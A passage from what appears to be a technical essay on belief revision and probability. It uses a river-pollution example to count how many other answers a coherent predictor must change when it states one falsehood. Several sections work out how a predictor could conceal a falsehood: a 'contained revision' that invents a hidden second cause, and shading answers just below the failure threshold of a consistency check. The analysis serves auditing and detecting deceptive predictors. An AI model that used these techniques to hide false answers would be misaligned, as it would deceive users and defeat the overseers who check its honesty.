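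If a base contains k kernels and no two of them share a premise, at least k premises must go, since each removal can break only one of those kernels. Sometimes more must go. Suppose that the solvent came from a single place. One witness says it was the factory or the tannery, another says the factory or the dye works, and a third says the factory or the paint shop. Any two of these statements imply that it was the factory. Each pair of these three derivations shares a statement, so the rule guarantees only one removal. But dropping one statement leaves two that still imply the conclusion, so two must go.

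Shared premises can also greatly reduce the number of other beliefs that must go when one is denied. Suppose a laboratory found the solvent in 300 samples of river water, and each finding implies A only with the further premise that the laboratory can identify this solvent. Dropping that one premise breaks all 300 derivations. The number of derivations is therefore a poor guide to how many beliefs must go, for the same reason that 10,000 false reassurances from a chatbot need not be 10,000 separate errors.

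The premise about the laboratory may also support other beliefs. Suppose the same laboratory found no solvent in the wells of 40 other villages. If those 40 clean results are derived beliefs, they lose their support and are dropped along with the premise. But the predictor could keep affirming them without contradiction, so none of these 40 changes is forced. Here too, consistency can require far fewer changes than we would make by carrying the falsehood through.

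This count doesn't require the recorded facts to be kept. A person can deny the release and still accept the missing 400 litres, the solvent in the fish and the entry in the log by dropping statements 2, 4 and 6. If the query set doesn't include those three conditional statements, no other answer has to change. Conditional questions mattered in the same way when the answers were probabilities.

### Which premise should go?

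When a belief is denied, one premise from each derivation of it must go, but logic doesn't determine which one. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, gives the example of someone who believes that the country Saturnia is hot and the country Urania is cold, then discovers that their climates are very similar. One of the two beliefs has to go, and giving up either one satisfies the AGM postulates.

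Gärdenfors proposed to settle such cases with epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The least entrenched beliefs should be given up first. Laws of nature explain a great deal, so they should usually rank above single facts. A belief cannot be more entrenched than its logical consequences, because anyone who gives up a consequence must also give up the belief. A conjunction is as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts.

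The creationists in *Dark Side Epistemology* did the reverse, keeping the facts of anatomy and giving up the general law. Entrenchment is a standard for reasonable inquirers, and a predictor that misstates A need not meet it. Its other false answers could just as well be the ones people are least likely to ask about. The hitting-set bound still applies because it depends only on consistency.

### AGM does not minimize change

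Logicians often summarize the AGM theory of belief revision in two maxims: change as few beliefs as possible, and give up the least entrenched ones. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that the theory follows neither.

The first maxim gives us no way to compare revisions of closed belief sets. Suppose K contains A, "the factory released solvent", and F, "fish died", and we revise it by not-A. One possible result keeps F and another drops it. The result that keeps F adds "the factory released no solvent and fish died", which is in neither K nor the other result. The result that drops F loses "the factory released solvent or fish died", which the other keeps. So although keeping F looks like the smaller change, each result differs from K in a way that the other doesn't. Rott proves that this is true of any two different results of revising K by a sentence that contradicts it, so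 the changes in one are never merely a part of the changes in the other.

The second maxim can fail even when the ranking is clear. Suppose someone believes A (the factory released solvent) and F (fish died), with F less entrenched than A, and is surest of all that at least one of them is true. They then learn that A is false. F and the conditional "if fish died, the factory released solvent" together imply A, so the person must give up one of them. The conditional is more entrenched than F, because A implies it and it therefore ranks at least as high as A. Yet AGM keeps F and drops the conditional, because the belief "A or F" survives the revision and, together with not-A, implies F.

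The more serious problem for counting forced changes is that the postulates don't limit how many beliefs a revision can remove. They permit a method that discards every old belief whenever the new sentence contradicts K, and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Parikh calls this the trivial update. Recovery doesn't rule it out, because it no longer protects the old beliefs once we add the denial. Trying to save as much as possible leads to the opposite problem. Rott shows that a revision that loses as few true beliefs as possible must settle every sentence in the language, including those K left open.

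Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, object that a belief set doesn't contain enough information to determine how it should change. Two people may both believe p and q and then learn that at least one of them is false. Each keeps the belief they were surer of, so they can end up with different beliefs even though they started with the same belief set and learned the same thing. A revision method therefore needs a ranking of how firmly the beliefs are held, as well as the beliefs themselves. AGM returns a new belief set but no new ranking, so it leaves the next revision undetermined.

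They also question the postulate that the new sentence is always accepted. A scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster, and who once sees two books of different weights land together, will probably not abandon the theory immediately. This is a good objection to AGM as an account of learning, but it matters less for falsification, where the false answer is fixed at the start and the only question is what else has to change.

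Attempts to handle repeated revisions have had odd results. In an example that Friedman and Halpern take from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, someone sees a strange animal and thinks it is a bird, notices that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. Under Craig Boutilier's method, which alters the ranking as little as possible, the person stops believing that the animal is red, even though the expert said nothing about its colour.

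### Beliefs with no vocabulary in common

Parikh looked for a rule that would protect unrelated beliefs. He has beliefs about where his children are, the health of his teeth and an election in India. If one of his children turns out to be somewhere else, his beliefs about the election should not change.

His rule relies on a person's vocabulary, meaning the elementary statements from which they build all their other beliefs. Dividing the vocabulary into two parts, L₁ and L₂, splits a belief set if the whole set follows from one sentence that uses only L₁ and another that uses only L₂. For example, if the vocabulary is P, Q, R and S, and somebody believes "P, and either Q or R", their beliefs split into a part about P, a part about Q and R together, and an empty part about S. Q and R stay together because the person believes that at least one of them is true, without knowing which.

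Parikh proved that, for a finite vocabulary, every belief set has a single finest splitting, which subdivides every other. Kourousias and Makinson's *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance* (2007) extended the theorem to infinite vocabularies. So once the vocabulary is fixed, there is always exactly one finest way to divide a person's beliefs into separate topics.

Under Parikh's relevance postulate, if a belief set splits between two separate vocabularies, L₁ and L₂, and the new sentence uses only L₁, then only the L₁ part may change. Parikh described a method that satisfies both this postulate and the six basic AGM postulates, which shows that they are compatible. When the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, the method takes the finest splitting, discards the old beliefs in the parts whose vocabulary the new sentence uses, and keeps the rest.

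For example, suppose somebody believes P, "Q or R", and S, then learns that P and Q are both false. The method discards P and "Q or R" and keeps S. It didn't have to discard "Q or R", which is consistent with the new information and, combined with it, implies R. The splitting limits which parts of the belief set can change, but the method can still discard more than it needs to within those parts. Parikh notes that a more careful method can be used within each part.

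Standard AGM doesn't guarantee even this much protection. Makinson and Kourousias (2006), in *Respecting relevance in belief change*, give an example with two elementary statements, which could be A and "the coin landed heads". The postulates allow a person who believes both and contracts by A to keep only "the factory released solvent if and only if the coin landed heads", losing the belief about the coin even though it had nothing to do with A. To prevent this, they suggest rewriting the beliefs in terms of the finest splitting before contracting, and report that an AGM contraction of the rewritten list never removes an irrelevant belief.

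Makinson and Kourousias don't think that everyone should always do this. Someone who holds the "if and only if" sentence more firmly than the belief about the coin would be right to keep the sentence. The relevance postulate treats elementary statements as the only things worth protecting, which they find hard to justify in theory but sometimes convenient for computing.

If the beliefs split into many small parts, a program needs to revise only the few that the new sentence mentions. This can save a lot of computation, because for most of the standard methods, deciding whether a sentence follows from a revised base is complete for Πᵖ₂, a class that includes all of NP and probably harder problems too.

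### Does a real model of the world split?

On one reading, beliefs divide too easily into independent parts. In Parikh's example, if he believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, meeting Susan and finding her plain should not affect his belief about Barbara. But if he believes that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, he may have to reconsider whether Barbara is rich.

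But a belief set can easily lose this distinction. If we represent the connection as "if Susan is beautiful, Barbara is rich", someone who believes that Barbara is rich is already committed to that conditional, so adding it doesn't change the belief set. The finest splitting separates the two women with or without it. Under the relevance postulate, giving up the belief that Susan is beautiful then leaves the belief that Barbara is rich in place, even if Susan's beauty was the only reason for it. Likewise, if someone is certain of both the release and the dead fish, the two are separate in their belief set.

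Later work repairs this by splitting the ranking as well as the beliefs. A ranking function assigns each complete situation a whole number for how surprising it would be, with 0 for the least surprising. Suppose the ranks are 0 for a release with dead fish, 1 for neither, 2 for a release with no dead fish and 2 for dead fish with no release. A ranking splits into separate parts if each situation's rank is the sum of the ranks of its parts. If this ranking split into the release and the fish, the absence of a release would add 2 and the absence of dead fish another 2, so "neither" would have a rank of 4. Its rank is 1, so the release and the fish belong in the same part. When this person denies the release, the least surprising situation left is the one with no dead fish, so they give up the belief about the fish too.

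Kern-Isberner and Brewka extended splitting to rankings in 2017. Other researchers have strengthened the postulate. *Dependence in Propositional Logic* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2018) discusses a version for belief update, where the world has changed and not just somebody's information about it. This version also requires the affected part to change in the same way whatever the unaffected part contains. Relevance is harder to combine with rules for repeated revision. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) reports conflicts between the two.

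Whether a ranking splits also depends on how we describe the situations it ranks. Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*, describe two programs on one computer. Usually both have internet access or neither does, but an odd firewall setting sometimes lets only one through. We could say which programs have access, or we could say whether the first has access and whether the odd setting is on. Both descriptions cover the same four situations, but a ranking can have a splitting under one description that it lacks under another. They also give a ranking over three statements that doesn't split at all, but does split when the same situations are described with three different statements. So even for a single predictor, the number of answers that a falsehood leaves unchanged may depend on which questions we choose.

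In ordinary language, most topics are connected in some way. Van Benthem (2025) remarks in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that it is a commonplace that people's beliefs fall into separate compartments, but a single belief can join two of them. Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh give an example in *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences*: a fact about the Taj Mahal becomes relevant to a fact about India through the belief that the Taj Mahal is in India. The more basic beliefs people have, the more likely they are to connect two subjects that seem unrelated.

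A predictor that has learned from much of what people have written would have a very large number of such connections. If the connections were random, an average of only two per statement would join about 80 percent of a very large collection of statements into a single cluster. Real connections aren't random and are surely denser within subjects than between them, but a detailed model of the world still seems more likely to consist of one huge part and some isolated facts, like the coin toss, than to split into many parts of similar size. The relevance postulate would then protect very little besides the isolated facts.

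One falsehood would not necessarily disturb everything in the huge part. Chopra and colleagues measure relevance by the number of intermediate beliefs needed to connect two statements, and they doubt that long chains are very useful. A chain of beliefs might connect European history to European music, then to music in general, then to Indian music, but few questions about Indian music depend on European history.

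Their own method of answering questions also shows how a falsehood could leave other answers unchanged. It keeps every sentence it has received, even if they conflict, and answers each question from a consistent selection of the relevant ones, taking the most relevant first and, among equally relevant ones, the most recent. Suppose that it receives statement 3 from the table (the dead fish contained the solvent), then statement 4 (if they did, the factory released it), and finally the false statement that the factory released nothing. Suppose also that it consults only sentences that share an elementary statement with the question. Asked whether the fish contained the solvent, it finds statements 3 and 4 and answers yes. Asked whether statement 4 is true, it also answers yes. Asked whether the factory released the solvent, it finds statement 4 and the denial, and answers no. The denial has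 changed only one answer, and each answer comes from a consistent set of sentences. But the three answers contradict each other, so anybody who compares them can see that something is wrong.

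## The fewest other answers that must change

A predictor that answers each question from a separate selection of sentences can confine a falsehood to one answer, but only by contradicting itself. A coherent predictor must change other answers too, and for small cases we can work out exactly how many.

In the river example, lowering A (the factory released solvent) from 0.8 to 0.5 forces no other change among the six plain probabilities. But if we also ask how likely it is that the factory released solvent and fish died, the honest answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so this answer must fall to 0.5 or below, whatever the predictor does with its other answers. In Bengio and colleagues' design, people can always ask such questions, because the query language includes the negation of every statement and the conjunction of any two, up to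 a limit on length.

### What the plain probabilities allow

George Boole worked out the limits on a conjunction in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in the 1930s:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

With P(A) at 0.8 and P(B) at 0.74, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.54 to 0.74. With P(A) at 0.5, the range is 0.24 to 0.5. The two ranges don't overlap, so the answer for "A and B" would have to change even if we knew nothing about how solvent affects fish.

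For the coin toss U, the honest probability of "A and U" is 0.4. After the shading, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so 0.4 can stay. If someone also asks about "A or U", the honest answer is 0.9. These two probabilities must add up to P(A) + P(U), which has fallen from 1.3 to 1.0, so one more answer has to change, even though the coin has nothing to do with the factory.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) list ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and use them to test language models' forecasts. The rules include the limits on "and" and "or", the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), and the law of total probability.

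De Finetti's fundamental theorem of probability covers all such cases. Under the theorem, coherent probabilities for a finite list of statements either fix the probability of a further statement or allow it to take any value in a closed interval (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023, *Constriction for sets of probabilities*). *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) gives the version for conditional probabilities, where the coherent values again form a closed interval.

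To apply the theorem to a falsehood, we treat A as the further statement and find the interval of values for P(A) that fit all the other answers. If the false value is in this interval, no other answer has to change. Otherwise, at least one does.

| Questions added to the six plain ones | Values of P(A) that fit the old answers | Fewest other changes when P(A) is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 0 |
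| A and B (0.72) | 0.72 to 0.98 | 1 |
| B given A (0.9) | 0 to 0.82 | 0 |
| B given not-A (0.1) | 0.71 to 1 | 1 |
| B given A, and B given not-A | 0.8 only | 1 |
| the same two, and the same for C | 0.8 only | 2 |
| A given U, and A given not-U (both 0.8) | 0.8 only | 1 |

Asking how likely fish deaths are if the factory released nothing exposes this falsehood. With the probability of a release at 0.5, keeping the old answer of 0.1 to that question would leave the overall probability of fish deaths below 0.74, even if solvent killed fish every time. Asking only how likely fish deaths are if the factory released solvent doesn't expose the falsehood, because the predictor hasn't committed to a probability of fish deaths without a release. If the falsehood is in the other direction, such as 0.9 instead of 0.8, the question about fish deaths given a release exposes it.

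### Computing the interval

The calculation assigns an unknown weight to each possible world, which is one of the 64 combinations of true and false for six statements. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each plain answer gives a linear equation. For example, the weights of the worlds in which fish died must add up to 0.74. A conditional answer also gives a linear equation, since P(B given A) = 0.9 means that the total weight of the worlds with both A and B is 0.9 times the total weight of the worlds with A.

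Two linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem, find the smallest and largest values of P(A) that these equations allow. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) works through an example with two statements that have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. A further statement, that the two are both true or both false, has a probability of 0.1 plus twice the probability that both are true. The probability that both are true can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the interval for the further statement runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Traders solve the same problem when they look for riskless profits. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as one result that can be read as being about either beliefs or prices.

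Checking all the answers at once can reveal conflicts that checking them in pairs would miss. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and who finds each gene in 60 percent of patients. The rates for any two of the genes are consistent with the doctor's hypothesis, but the rates for all three are not, because patients would then have an average of 1.8 genes and the hypothesis requires at least 2.

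The number of worlds doubles with every statement, so 100 statements have about 10³⁰. Finger discusses probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical formulas is coherent. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found a method that solves every case in polynomial time. If k answers are coherent, some distribution that gives positive weight to at most k + 1 worlds produces them all, so a proof of coherence can be short even though finding it may take very long.

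Finding the fewest changes is harder still, because we also have to choose which answers to change. A computer can try all 8,192 possible choices for 13 other answers, but for 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to try. For large query sets, looking for a lower bound on the number of changes is more practical.

### Counting separate identities

The law of total probability links P(A) to three other answers about the fish:

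P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × (1 − P(A)).

If the predictor changes P(A) by δ and leaves the other three answers unchanged, the right-hand side changes by δ times the contrast, P(B given A) minus P(B given not-A). Here the change is −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24, the earlier gap between 0.74 and 0.50. If the contrast isn't zero, the equation fails and at least one of the other three answers must change.

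Suppose the query set contains k identities like this one, each linking P(A) to its own group of other answers, with no answer except P(A) appearing in more than one identity. Each identity holds for the honest answers but fails if only P(A) changes. To repair an identity, the predictor must change at least one answer in its group. The groups share no answers, so no single change can repair two identities, and at least k other answers must change. The same proof works for inequalities that fail when only P(A) changes, such as the limits set by the separate findings about the end-Cretaceous impact.

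For the river, take as the query set all the numbers in the original table, which are six plain probabilities and eight conditional ones. Three identities contain P(A). One links it to the valve, one to the fish and one to the wells, and they share no other answer. So at least three answers must change, and three are enough:

- P(A given not-V) falls from 0.7 to 0.2;
- P(B given not-A) rises from 0.1 to 0.58;
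- P(C given not-A) rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

The other ten answers stay the same. If the predictor instead carried the falsehood through, it would change six answers: the plain probabilities of V, B, C and D, and both probabilities of a release given the state of the valve.

The answers about illness can all stay the same because P(D) is linked to P(A) only through P(C), and the predictor can repair the wells identity by changing P(C given not-A) while leaving P(C) as it is. If the predictor instead lowered P(C) to 0.35, the identity for illness would fail, and the predictor would have to lower P(D) to 0.1375 or change one of the probabilities of illness given the state of the wells. The minimum therefore rises with the number of answers that questions in the query set tie directly to A, and a long chain of effects doesn't raise it by itself.

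The count can also be misleadingly high. For an unrelated statement such as U, the honest probability of a release is 0.8 given heads and 0.8 given tails. If the query set includes both questions, at least one of the answers must change when P(A) falls to 0.5. If it includes both questions for each of a thousand unrelated coins, at least a thousand answers must change. But all of these are the question about A with an irrelevant condition attached. Asking instead how likely heads is given a release or given no release adds nothing to the count, because the contrast is zero. To measure how well connected a fact is, the count should therefore use questions about other statements given A and leave out questions about A itself.

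### Scoring an incomplete repair

A real predictor may violate some of the identities, so we need a way to measure by how much. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (Richardson, 2022) gives a measure that Bengio and colleagues cite when describing how their predictor should learn by removing inconsistencies. For any single probability distribution, Richardson adds up its divergences from the stated answers, each weighted by the confidence in that answer. The inconsistency is the smallest such total over all distributions, and it is zero if the answers are coherent.

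Suppose that the predictor reports 0.5 for A and changes nothing about the fish. The answers then give two conflicting probabilities for B: the stated 0.74, and the 0.50 that follows from the others. With equal confidence in every answer, Richardson's formula gives

−2 ln(√(0.74 × 0.50) + √(0.26 × 0.50)) = 0.063.

Paleka and colleagues derive the same formula from betting, as the profit a trader can guarantee against a forecaster whose probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. They count a check as failed when this score reaches 0.01, roughly what a forecaster loses by giving a statement 0.5 and its negation 0.6. A score of 0.063 clearly fails. But when δ is small, the score is roughly proportional to δ². Lowering A to 0.75 gives a score of only 0.002, and the score doesn't reach 0.01 until A falls to about 0.69. A predictor can therefore lower A by about 0.1 and leave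 the fish identity unrepaired without failing such a test.

Richardson also proves that adding a belief never lowers the inconsistency, so an auditor loses nothing by asking more questions. The additional answers can also help show which one is false. Thimm (2012), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, measures inconsistency as the smallest total change to the stated numbers that would make them coherent. If we have only the four answers about the release and the fish, the smallest change is to lower P(B) by 0.24. Restoring A to 0.8 would take a change of 0.3, so the smallest change keeps the falsehood and alters a true answer. If we add the three answers about the wells, keeping the falsehood requires a total change of 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39, and restoring A is now the smaller change. In cases like this one, the smallest change restores the honest value once the absolute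 values of the contrasts add up to more than 1.

### The contained revision

A predictor can keep its answers consistent with one another without changing any answer that leaves A out. Let x stand for one of the 32 combinations of true and false for V, B, C, D and U. In the contained revision, the predictor keeps every P(x) and picks a new value of P(A given x) for each x, between 0 and 1, so that the average weighted by P(x) is 0.5. The result is always a probability distribution, since each P(x) is only divided differently between A and not-A. Every answer that doesn't mention A follows from the values of P(x), so none of them changes, including conditional answers such as how likely contaminated wells are given dead fish.

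The simplest choice is to set P(A given x) to 0.5 for every x. But then the release would be unrelated to everything, and fish deaths would have a probability of 0.74 whether or not the factory had released solvent. A less conspicuous choice is to multiply each honest P(A given x) by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.5, as required, and every probability conditional on A stays the same. (To shade a probability upwards, we would scale down P(not-A given x) instead.)

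All the distortion is then in the answers that suppose not-A. For the fish, the predictor has to satisfy

0.74 = 0.9 × 0.5 + P(B given not-A) × 0.5,

so P(B given not-A) rises from 0.1 to 0.58. It couldn't keep the 0.1 and adjust P(B given A) instead, because that probability would have to be (0.74 − 0.05)/0.5 = 1.38. Adjusting P(B given A) alone works only for small falsehoods, down to a P(A) of about 0.71.

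By the same calculation, P(C given not-A) rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But repairing the fish and the wells separately isn't enough. The honest probability that fish died and the wells are contaminated is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.434.

In the honest model, dead fish (B) and contaminated wells (C) are independent once we know whether the factory released solvent (A). If the predictor kept them independent given not-A, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.386 instead of the honest model's 0.434, so an answer that doesn't involve A would change. To keep that answer at 0.434, the predictor has to raise P(B and C given not-A) from 0.232, its value under independence, to 0.328. Then, even if the factory released nothing, the probability of contaminated wells is 0.57 with dead fish and 0.17 without.

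The revision moves 0.3 of the total probability from "the factory released solvent" to "the factory released nothing, but everything else happened as if it had", in effect adding a second polluter. Given not-A, the second case has probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which accounts for all the new numbers. For the fish, for instance, the new probability given not-A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The second polluter also has to be more active when the factory's valve is faulty, to preserve the correlation between the valve and the fish in the honest answers. Given that the factory released nothing, the probability of dead fish is 0.80 with a faulty valve and 0.47 with a sound one, where the honest answer is 0.1 in both cases. These answers are coherent, and only someone who knows that a faulty valve can't kill fish if it lets nothing out can object that they are absurd.

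Of the 1,458 plain and conditional questions about the river, the scaled contained revision changes the answers to 512 besides P(A). Carrying the change through, by what philosophers call Jeffrey's rule, also changes 512. In both cases, 242 of these answers are conditional probabilities of A. In the contained revision, the other 270 suppose that the factory released nothing, while in the carried-through revision they leave the release open. Some other revision might change fewer answers, but containment clearly doesn't make a falsehood small. It moves the changes to questions that mention A, and few people may think to ask how many fish would have died without a release.

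Bengio and colleagues remark that fixing one factual variable puts consistency pressure on the entire dataset. Changing only the answers that mention the variable can fully relieve this pressure. The 512 changes all follow from one multiplication by 0.625, so they might count as little more than one independent deviation, which is the paper's unit of measurement.

### When the other statements settle A

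The invented polluter works only while the query set has no name for it. Suppose that people also ask about two further statements: R, "solvent entered the river", and S, "solvent entered the river from a source other than the factory". Let the honest probabilities be 0.81 for R and 0.05 for S. If solvent entered the river and none came from elsewhere, the factory must have released it. That gives

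P(A) ≥ P(R) − P(S) = 0.76,

and P(A) can't exceed P(R) either, so it must lie between 0.76 and 0.81. A predictor that reports 0.5 has to lower its answer about R, raise its answer about S, or do some of each. Neither statement mentions the factory's release as such, and yet at least one of these answers must change.

Some combinations x of the other statements logically imply A, so P(A given x) must be 1 for those. Others rule A out, so P(A given x) must be 0. The predictor can choose P(A given x) only for the remaining combinations. A contained revision is therefore possible exactly when the false value is at least the total probability of the combinations that imply A, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that rule it out. Mathematicians call these limits the inner and outer measure of A. Caprio and Seidenfeld describe the corresponding result in measure theory, where a set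 without a measure of its own can receive a value between the two. If every possible combination either implies A or rules it out, the limits are equal, and any falsehood about A must change the probability of some other statement.

More detailed statements about the same event are the most obvious example. Suppose the honest probability is 0.75 that the factory released at least 10 litres, 0.7 for at least 100 litres, 0.6 for at least 1,000 and 0.3 for at least 10,000. Each of these implies A, so none can be more probable than A. When P(A) falls to 0.5, the first three answers must all fall to 0.5 or below. If people ask about twenty thresholds whose honest probabilities are above 0.5, all twenty answers must fall.

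Evidence for a release has this effect only if it logically implies the release. "The inspector knows that the factory released solvent" implies A, because nobody can know something false. "The inspector reported that the factory released solvent" does not, since the inspector could be lying or mistaken. This distinction matters for the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, because its training data record most ordinary text as communication acts, meaning statements that a particular source made a particular claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Even a thousand recorded reports of a release don't logically imply that it happened, so the predictor could deny the release without changing its answer about any of them, as it could with the film of Gretta's egg.

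## How far the change travels when it is carried through

A contained revision keeps every answer that doesn't involve A, but it produces odd answers about fish that die when no solvent is present. A predictor can instead let the change in A spread to everything correlated with it. A simple formula gives the size of each change, and the changes usually shrink with distance from A.

### Jeffrey's rule

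The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the formula in the 1960s, for observations that change a probability without making anybody certain, such as a glimpse of coloured cloth by candlelight. If the glimpse affects only how likely A is, then our probabilities given A, and our probabilities given not-A, should stay as they were. Writing P′ for the new probabilities, Jeffrey's rule gives any other statement B the value

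P′(B) = P(B given A) × P′(A) + P(B given not-A) × (1 − P′(A)).

This is the law of total probability with the new value for A, so each plain answer moves by δ times its contrast:

P′(B) − P(B) = δ × (P(B given A) − P(B given not-A)).

In the river example δ is −0.3.

| | Given A | Given not-A | Contrast | Honest answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, valve faulty | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.2875 |
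| B, fish died | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| C, wells contaminated | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| D, villagers ill | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.1375 |
| U, coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The figures for the valve come from Bayes' theorem. For example, P(V given A) = 0.4 × 0.95 / 0.8 = 0.475. A contrast depends on which statement we suppose and which we ask about. A faulty valve raises the probability of a release by 0.25, while a release raises the probability of a faulty valve by 0.375.

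The rule also determines every conditional answer. It multiplies the probability of each possible world in which the factory released solvent by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and that of every other world by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

A predictor can't use the rule twice to falsify A and then put a conspicuous answer back. Suppose it has lowered A to 0.5, which took the fish down to 0.50, and now applies Jeffrey's rule to the fish to restore them to 0.74. Dead fish are strong evidence of solvent, so the probability of a release climbs back to

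0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692,

and almost two thirds of the falsehood is gone. In the opposite order, restoring the fish does nothing, since they are still at 0.74, and the release ends at 0.5. Whether successive revisions should commute in this way is one of the questions that Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, take up in comparing Jeffrey's rule with a method of Judea Pearl's.

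### Setting A from outside

In his work on causation, Pearl distinguishes learning that something happened from making it happen. Suppose an inspector takes control of the factory's outlet and tosses a coin to decide whether to open it. The probability of a release is now 0.5, whatever the state of the valve. To model this intervention, we delete the arrow from V to A and keep the others.

The effects of a release get the same new values as under Jeffrey's rule: 0.50 for the fish, 0.35 for the wells and 0.1375 for illness. But the valve stays at 0.40, because the inspector's coin gives no information about it. The intervention changes what comes after A but not what comes before it, much like the tiny miracle that makes Nixon press the button in Lewis's example.

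An intervention therefore changes three of the plain answers, one fewer than Jeffrey's rule. But it also distorts conditional answers. The honest probability of a faulty valve is 0.475 given that the factory released solvent and 0.1 given that it didn't. After the intervention, both are 0.40, and anyone who knows what a valve does could object that this treats valves as irrelevant to leaks.

The predictor could keep the probability of a faulty valve at 0.40, and still dependent on the release, by lowering the probability of a release from 0.95 to 0.65 with a faulty valve and from 0.7 to 0.4 with a sound one. The overall probability of a release would then be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5, as required. But the probability of a faulty valve would rise from 0.475 to 0.52 given a release, and from 0.1 to 0.28 given no release. The predictor cannot keep 0.40, 0.475 and 0.1 together once the probability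 of a release is 0.5, because the law of total probability would then make the probability of a faulty valve 0.2875.

Jeffrey's rule seems the better model of a falsehood carried through consistently, because misstating the probability of a release changes nothing in the factory.

### Fading along a chain

The answer about illness changed much less than the answer about the wells. The release affects illness only through the wells, and contrasts multiply along such a chain. The wells have a contrast of 0.5 with respect to the release, and illness has a contrast of 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 with respect to the wells, so illness has a contrast of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 with respect to the release.

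If every link has the same contrast c, a statement n links away from A moves by |δ| × cⁿ. When c is below 1, the movement shrinks quickly with distance, but the number of statements at each distance can grow quickly too. In an example tree, A has three effects, each of those has three effects, and so on. Here δ is 0.3, and an answer is counted if it moves by at least a detection threshold ε.

| Contrast per link | Links reached at ε = 0.01 | Answers moved at ε = 0.01 | Answers moved at ε = 0.02 |
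|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 120 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1,092 | 363 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 21,523,359 | 797,160 |

The number of answers that must change is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 at a contrast of 0.5 and about 21.5 million at a contrast of 0.8. A moderate increase in the strength of the links therefore turns a small local disturbance into an enormous one.

The largest number in the table, 21.5 million answers, is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. Two thirds of those answers are on the fifteenth level, where each moves by 0.0106, barely over the threshold. Doubling the threshold removes 96 percent of the 21.5 million. The number also assumes a contrast of 0.8 at every link, which is very strong. A statement has that contrast if, for example, it is 90 percent likely when its neighbour is true and 10 percent likely when its neighbour is false. The river example has one such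 link, from the solvent to the fish, and fifteen in a row would be remarkable.

### What distant answers show together

A change too small to notice in any single answer may still be noticeable across many answers together. Probability theorists have studied this as broadcasting on a tree. The root of the tree holds a random bit, and each node below it receives its parent's bit, with a fixed chance that the bit flips. The problem is to guess the root's bit from all the bits on a distant level. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) describes versions of this problem from the study of magnets, unreliable computer circuits, and genetics. In the genetic version, the root is an ancestor and the flips are mutations.

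If a link flips the bit with probability f, its contrast is 1 − 2f. A contrast of 0.8 therefore means that one bit in ten flips, and a contrast of 0.5 that one in four does. With b branches at every node, the distant level still carries information about the root when

b × c² > 1,

and the information dies out when b × c² is below 1. This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, whose theorems of 1966 imply the first half. The second half took much longer. Mathematicians settled it for regular trees only in 1995, and Evans and colleagues then extended the threshold to trees of any shape.

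The contrast is squared because the pattern has to stand out from random variation. A level n links down has bⁿ bits. Switching the root from 0 to 1 changes the expected number of 1s on that level by bⁿcⁿ, while chance alone makes the number vary by roughly the square root of bⁿ. As n grows, the change does not shrink relative to the chance variation only if bc is at least √b, that is, if bc² is at least 1.

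With three branches, the threshold is at a contrast of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The tree with a contrast of 0.8 is above it, since 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. Somebody who sees all the bits on any level of that tree, however far down, can guess the root correctly at least 85 percent of the time, by a lower bound that Evans and colleagues prove. The tree with a contrast of 0.5 is below the threshold, since 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. It has about 3.5 billion bits twenty links down, and their upper bound implies that the best guess from all of them is right at most 54 percent of the time.

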